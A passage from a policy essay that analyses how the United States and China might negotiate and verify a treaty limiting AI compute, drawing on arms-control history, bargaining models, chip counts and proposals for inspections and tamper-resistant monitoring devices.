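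Legislatures may help too. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin argues that involving a legislature makes a promise more credible because the deal's opponents show their strength before it takes effect. The classic study on courts is Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), which examines England after the revolution of 1688. Once Parliament controlled public money and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will, lenders trusted the Crown to repay them. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years.

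Audience costs would hold a leader to a compute deal only if the audience cared about the promise. Many American voters might applaud a president who tore up limits on American AI, especially limits agreed with China. Autocrats also have audiences. Jessica Weeks, in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), found that threats by most kinds of autocracy were about as credible as those of democracies, because senior officials can punish a leader who backs down. The exceptions included regimes built around one person. China's party leadership once looked like a good example of collective control, but less so since 2018, when the legislature removed presidential term limits, allowing Xi to stay in office.

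The American record on arms control is worse than the theory predicts. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 on his own authority. When 32 members of the House sued, a federal judge dismissed the case. President Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.

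Some of these withdrawals are more damaging than others. Washington had accused Russia of violating the missile treaty for years, and a country that leaves a broken agreement isn't necessarily unreliable. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the more troubling precedent. President Obama made it without the Senate's approval, and Trump abandoned it in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The United States has also joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice, each time after a change of president.

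Chip policy has changed even faster, within a single presidency. In early November 2025, Trump said China could deal with Nvidia "but not in terms of the most advanced" chips. By January 2026 his administration was reviewing licenses for the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, and by November 2026 it had announced new limits.

China's record isn't much steadier. In October 2022 Xi told a party congress that China had held firmly to its zero-Covid policy. Seven weeks later, after street protests, the government dropped most of the testing and quarantine rules and called the change an "optimization". In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye observed fewer Chinese attacks on companies, but it dated the decline to mid-2014, a year before the pledge. By 2018 a senior American official was accusing China of breaking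 the pledge, which Beijing denied.

In its 2020 trade deal with the United States, China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought about 57% of the promised total, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, and the targets were unrealistic from the start. But state-owned companies do much of China's buying of farm goods and energy, so Beijing's control over the economy should have helped it keep the promise.

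When Washington leaves an agreement, it usually announces the decision, often with the six months' notice that arms treaties require. That would warn Beijing, though a company could train a large model in less time. When Beijing changes course, it may never say so, and its partner could spend years honoring limits that Beijing had dropped.

Congress could make an American promise somewhat harder to abandon. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and it could write the same condition into a compute law. No court has ruled on whether the NATO provision is constitutional. Without such a condition, a new president could drop an executive agreement signed in 2027 less than two years later. Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, but he is 73 and has no obvious successor, and whoever follows him could reverse the policy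 quickly and without a formal process.

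## How does the asymmetry change the terms of a deal?

The same rules would affect the two countries differently because the United States has so much more compute than China. If both totals were wrong by 5%, the United States could be hiding nearly half as much compute as China has altogether. An inspector in China might learn which sanctions are working, while one in the United States might learn how to steal an AI model. A deal is more likely to work if it requires each government to give the other the same confidence but lets each choose how. The United States probably has the stronger bargaining position on limits, and China on inspections.

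### Enough openness, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* models the conflict between openness and security as a bargaining problem. State A offers State B a settlement of their disputes, and B may secretly build weapons to get a better one. A can respond with war, a buildup of its own or sanctions. B can admit inspectors, who make cheating easier to detect but may also learn things that would help A in a conflict.

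B keeps the deal if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the expected gain. Without the model's discount on future payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret buildup succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that A detects a buildup that hasn't succeeded yet.
- S is the value that a deal adds for both states together, which is the most A can offer B for complying.
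- G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A had caught and punished it.
- k is the cost of the buildup.

Success also ends the deal, because B would reveal its new weapons to demand better terms, so λ appears on both sides.

Suppose S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and a buildup has a 10% chance of success. The right side is then 3, and A needs at least a 22% chance of detecting the buildup in each period. If the chance of success were 20%, A would need at least 63%. Better training methods could have a similar effect, because a hidden cluster of the same size would produce a dangerous model sooner.

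This sets the least openness A will accept. B would refuse inspections if A would learn so much from them that it would rather attack or sanction B than keep the deal, and this sets the most openness B can accept. A deal is possible only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness carried no such danger, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was.

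In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both build weapons, and the main results still hold. Each state then has its own minimum and maximum. Suppose that openness means a number of inspections of data centers each year:

| Inspections a year | Least the other side needs | Most the host can bear |
|---|---|---|
| In China | 12 | 20 |
| In the United States | 30 | 40 |

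If Beijing needed at least 30 inspections in the United States but could safely host at most 20, no single number would work for both countries. A treaty with 15 inspections in China and 35 in the United States would suit both. These numbers are invented, but the reasons behind them are realistic. The United States has more large sites to check, and each visit in China would reveal more about its shortage of chips.

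In the model, A has to choose between keeping the deal and imposing sanctions, but Washington already imposes sanctions and could continue during a deal, using China's declarations to target them better. That lowers Beijing's maximum. Washington could raise it by promising not to use the declarations for sanctions, for instance through an amnesty for smuggled chips. Beijing would then watch whether the companies it had named began to appear on the Entity List.

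Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state, especially if its military owns the sites, than for a state with a free press where civilian companies own them. This is only partly true for compute, because American data centers belong to civilian companies but usually hold models more worth stealing. The United States can therefore probably accept more counting of its chips than China can, but less inspection of what the chips are doing.

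In the early 1930s, Britain was in something like China's position. It resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would show how weak those forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The naval powers did limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspectors.

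### Trucks, tanks and chips

AI is harder to limit than battleships because the same technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals a lot about other parts of the armed forces and economy.

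A civilian uranium plant looks much like one that makes bomb fuel, but nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why states accepted nuclear inspections. With drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology, civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and the only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and American officials feared that inspections would expose other military secrets.

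Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too, and expect attempts to control it to fail. Their forecast may not hold for compute, because their data leave out components such as microprocessors and their argument is about telling military AI systems from civilian ones. A cap on the number of chips doesn't require that distinction, since every chip counts toward it, whether a hospital or a missile laboratory uses it.

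The drawback is that the cap also restricts civilian users. Coe and Vaynman give the example of the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Nobody would then have had to tell army trucks from delivery trucks, but the powers would have lost the delivery trucks. A compute cap would be a milder version of that bargain. American companies would bear most of the burden, since they own most of the chips.

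A limit on training is in the dead zone, because a cluster that is training a banned model looks from outside like one that is answering customers' questions. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behavior instead of capabilities. The US government announced an understanding of this kind in November 2026, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A rule about behavior needs no list of chips, but the other side may learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

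### What a 5% error hides

At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, while China's official total was about 1.6 million.

| H100-equivalents | US companies | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| Hidden by a 5% error | 700,000 | 80,000 |
| Accuracy needed to hide no more than 50,000 | 0.4% | 3% |

The comparison is rough because the American figure covers only five companies and includes their chips abroad, while the Chinese one covers what officials counted on Chinese territory. The two totals also use different number formats, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before they start running. But even if the American total were only 10 million, a 5% error would hide half a million.

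A rule that let each country leave the same percentage of its compute undeclared would suit Washington, because the United States could hide nearly nine sites the size of Huawei's in Horinger and China only one. A fixed allowance would suit Beijing, because American companies could hardly meet it. If their stock grew by half in a year, about 19,000 H100-equivalents would arrive every day, so three days of deliveries would exceed an allowance of 50,000. China's official total grew by about 4,400 a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the same allowance would cover 11 days of that growth. Negotiators who chose a fixed number would need a separate rule for chips in transit.

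Which rule is fairer depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the two governments care only about the balance between them, a percentage is reasonable. On these figures, the United States has 8.8 times as much compute as China. A hidden 5% would raise the ratio to 9.2 if it were American or lower it to 8.3 if it were Chinese, and neither change matters much.

If a deal is meant to prevent dangerous training, the absolute number of chips matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At peak FP16 speed, 50,000 H100s would pass that limit in less than six hours. They would need about 23 days to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in President Biden's revoked order, and more than seven months to reach 10²⁷. Real clusters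 would take perhaps twice as long, but an allowance of 50,000 chips would still make the draft's ban useless.

The same arithmetic explains the draft's very low limit on unmonitored chips, 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at peak speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. A government that wanted looser rules for small owners would have to accept larger unmonitored training runs.

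### Whose chips are they?

A count of China's compute by territory would leave out the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's 90% range is 600,000 to 1.8 million, and the biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle. A count by owner would assign the Johor cluster to whoever holds title to the servers, and a count by user would assign China whatever ByteDance used there.

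Counting by location or by owner gives similar totals, about 14 million for the United States and 1.6 million for China. Counting by user raises China's total by 64%, to about 2.6 million, and lowers the American total by at most 7%.

Beijing would therefore prefer to count by location. It could borrow ChinaTalk's argument that delays over long distances probably made the rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. A reader of the article objected that distance shouldn't prevent training. This seems right, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, and the engineers in Beijing only have to send instructions and collect results.

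Washington would want the rented chips counted as China's, but American companies might not, because a list of users would expose their customers. All four major American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese companies.

The dispute would intensify if the agreement capped compute. Under a cap by owner, every chip that Oracle rented to ByteDance would use up part of the American allowance, so American companies would have a reason to drop their Chinese customers. Under a cap by location, companies from both countries could avoid the limit by building in Malaysia or the Gulf. Ownership is also legally complicated. Epoch AI notes that outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centers and will own part of Hyperion, a site that Meta is building.

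Location is probably the best main rule for counting chips, provided that the main host countries join the agreement. Each large site's entry could name the owner and the largest tenants, so that negotiators could also work out totals by owner and tenant from the same list. The two governments could check these entries against each other, because both the owner and the tenant would have records of rented chips. If Oracle reported renting 100,000 chips to ByteDance, ByteDance's report to Beijing should include the same 100,000. Analysts make a similar check when they compare one country's export figures with another's import figures.

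### Who has more leverage?

States use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to reduce danger. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) found that the Nixon administration pursued both in negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. With AI, the advantage would depend on what the agreement limited.

A freeze on the number of chips would preserve an American lead of almost nine to one, while a ban on larger training runs would stop both countries at about the same point. The draft treaty acknowledges that it would give up the American lead in AI. It also estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so the lead in chips has produced a fairly small lead in models. Washington would probably propose a chip freeze first, and Beijing a training ban, because each would lose less that way.

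Washington also has the better alternative if talks fail. It can keep building and restricting China's supply, while Chinese companies have to rely on Huawei's chips and whatever others they can buy, rent or smuggle. This gives the United States more leverage in negotiating limits, but that leverage would shrink if American leaders came to fear the race itself more than losing it.

Inspections are different because, as in the Cold War, the more open country would learn more from them. The United States would therefore probably concede more than China to get them.

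The obvious offer in return for Chinese openness is access to better chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep export controls out of the talks. They prefer a modest exchange of technical practices on risks such as cyberattacks over a deal modeled on arms control. This may be realistic for a first dialogue, but without export controls to negotiate over, Washington has little to offer that would persuade Beijing to open its data centers.

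Beijing could use China's national platform to have a list of sites ready before the United States does and make Washington look like the obstacle to a deal. Washington could reduce that advantage by publishing voluntary reports from the five hyperscalers.

Domestic politics could change the bargaining more than any registry. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that the uncertainty following a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while states that had expected deception take a risk on intensive verification. The United States and China look more like the second group. If she is right, a new leader in either country might be more likely to produce a demanding agreement than a vague one.

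### Equal duties or equal confidence

Identical duties are easy to explain to a legislature or a nationalist public, but they can give the two sides unequal coverage. China reported 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips in September 2026. If a treaty allowed each side ten visits a year, the visits would cover 19% of those facilities but only 2.5% of the 403 large American sites listed by Guidi and colleagues. Many of the 403 probably do mostly ordinary cloud work, but even if only 100 had large AI clusters, ten visits would cover 10% of them, about half the share in China.

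Beijing would object to that, and Washington would object to letting each side visit the same share of the other's sites instead. American companies might then host almost eight times as many inspectors, though they also own almost nine times as much compute. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, questions the common assumption that arms control has to preserve parity and symmetry. An American president would still find it hard to defend a treaty with eight visits to Virginia and Texas for every one to Inner Mongolia.

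Using different methods in each country could produce similar confidence with a smaller gap in the number of visits. In China, Beijing could hand over the national platform's log of which chips were running at which sites. Inspectors would choose which sites to visit only after receiving the log, then compare it with the servers and electricity meters there. In the United States, companies would file lists of chips under penalty of law, and inspectors would check them against delivery records from Nvidia and from the factories that make Google's chips.

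Washington would object that the Chinese government controls the platform. Choosing the sites to check after Beijing has submitted the log would partly answer this, because officials wouldn't know which sites would be checked and would have to falsify the records of every one. But it wouldn't find chips that had never connected to the platform. Beijing would object that American companies could leave out chips and that the US government might not notice. The delivery records would help, although they are also American.

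The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty got past a similar deadlock when American negotiators changed how they proposed to verify it. They dropped their demand to inspect any suspicious site, and devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the legal missiles made there. Soviet leaders also reconsidered their own military's objections and decided that the officers were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Xi's government might find that some local officials who opposed inspections were hiding inflated statistics.

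### Thresholds and stages

A threshold reduces the number of sites that inspectors have to monitor. If it were 10,000 chips, China would have about 52 sites to declare. Washington would object that Chinese companies could build many sites with 9,000 chips each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, warns that improvements in distributed training could let several sites of around 5,000 chips work together on one large run. The draft treaty's limit is far lower, at 16 chips.

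Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to allow larger sites safely. An operator could arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users' questions but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the software.

Chinese companies would have good reason to object to a 128-chip limit. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's peak speed, and Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times as much. A group of 128 chips would therefore equal about 100 H100s if they were 910Cs and 320 if they were B200s. Setting the limit in H100-equivalents would fix that. Companies in both countries would still complain that they couldn't switch chips from serving customers to training new models.

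A staged deal would let each government test the other before revealing anything dangerous. They could first exchange national compute totals in an agreed number format, then exchange lists of large sites, then allow a few visits, and only then share records of use. Beijing would object that it was handing over targets for sanctions while the sanctions continued, and Washington would object to making early concessions for information it mostly had already. One possible answer is a separate concession for each stage. For example, the Commerce Department could license a limited batch of chips for the sites Beijing had listed and opened to visits.

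Once Washington has sold chips and Beijing has shared a list, neither can take back what it gave, so the early batches would have to be small. The draft treaty also proposes phasing in its restrictions, though its goal of halting progress toward superintelligence goes far beyond an exchange of lists.

### Who does the inspecting?

Neutral inspectors could in principle remove the conflict between openness and security by having full access but reporting only whether a country was complying. Coe and Vaynman argue, however, that a state may fear that the inspectors are biased or that its rival will plant spies among them.

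Iraq had good grounds for that fear in the 1990s. The CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam kept inspectors out to protect himself, since the inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived and question the office that ran his security. They reject the common explanation that he wanted to look strong to Iran. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Similarly, Beijing might close a data center to inspectors because it held smuggled chips or police records, and Washington would suspect a secret training run.

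Either government might object to neutral inspectors, Beijing because of this history and Washington because a leaked American model would be so valuable. The draft treaty would let both countries verify compliance independently and make them the first members of the executive council governing the agreement, so neither would have to rely on an international agency's word. That would reassure the two governments, but every inspector would work for a rival. As a compromise, neutral staff could inspect buildings while each government continued to use its own satellites and intelligence.

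### People now, devices later

Scher and Thiergart point out that people can often do checks that technology isn't ready to do. In their low-tech plan, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to check that no declared chips leave. Governments could start this as soon as they agreed on access.

The high-tech alternative is to have chips report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but an operator who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

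The American hyperscalers would oppose physical access most strongly, because they have the most sites and the most valuable models. Chinese companies with smuggled chips would oppose it too, and Beijing might worry about cameras that Americans had installed. Inspectors can count and film without seeing any software, so negotiators could start there and put the cameras at doors and loading docks instead of in front of screens. Cameras can't show what the chips are doing, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a record of every large job. The operator would have to show that these jobs left too few chip-hours for a forbidden run. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs in a data center that both governments trusted, though none exists yet.

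Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of device in less than two years. This tamper-resistant processor would sit beside an existing chip and could record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. The draft treaty also starts with on-site inspectors and reduces inspections as the technology improves.

American companies would worry that the inspectors would never leave. The 1987 missile treaty offers a partial answer, because it set an end date for inspections, after which each side relied on its own intelligence. A compute treaty could also set an end date for physical access, but satellites can't show how chips are being used, so the date would have to depend on whether the monitoring devices worked.
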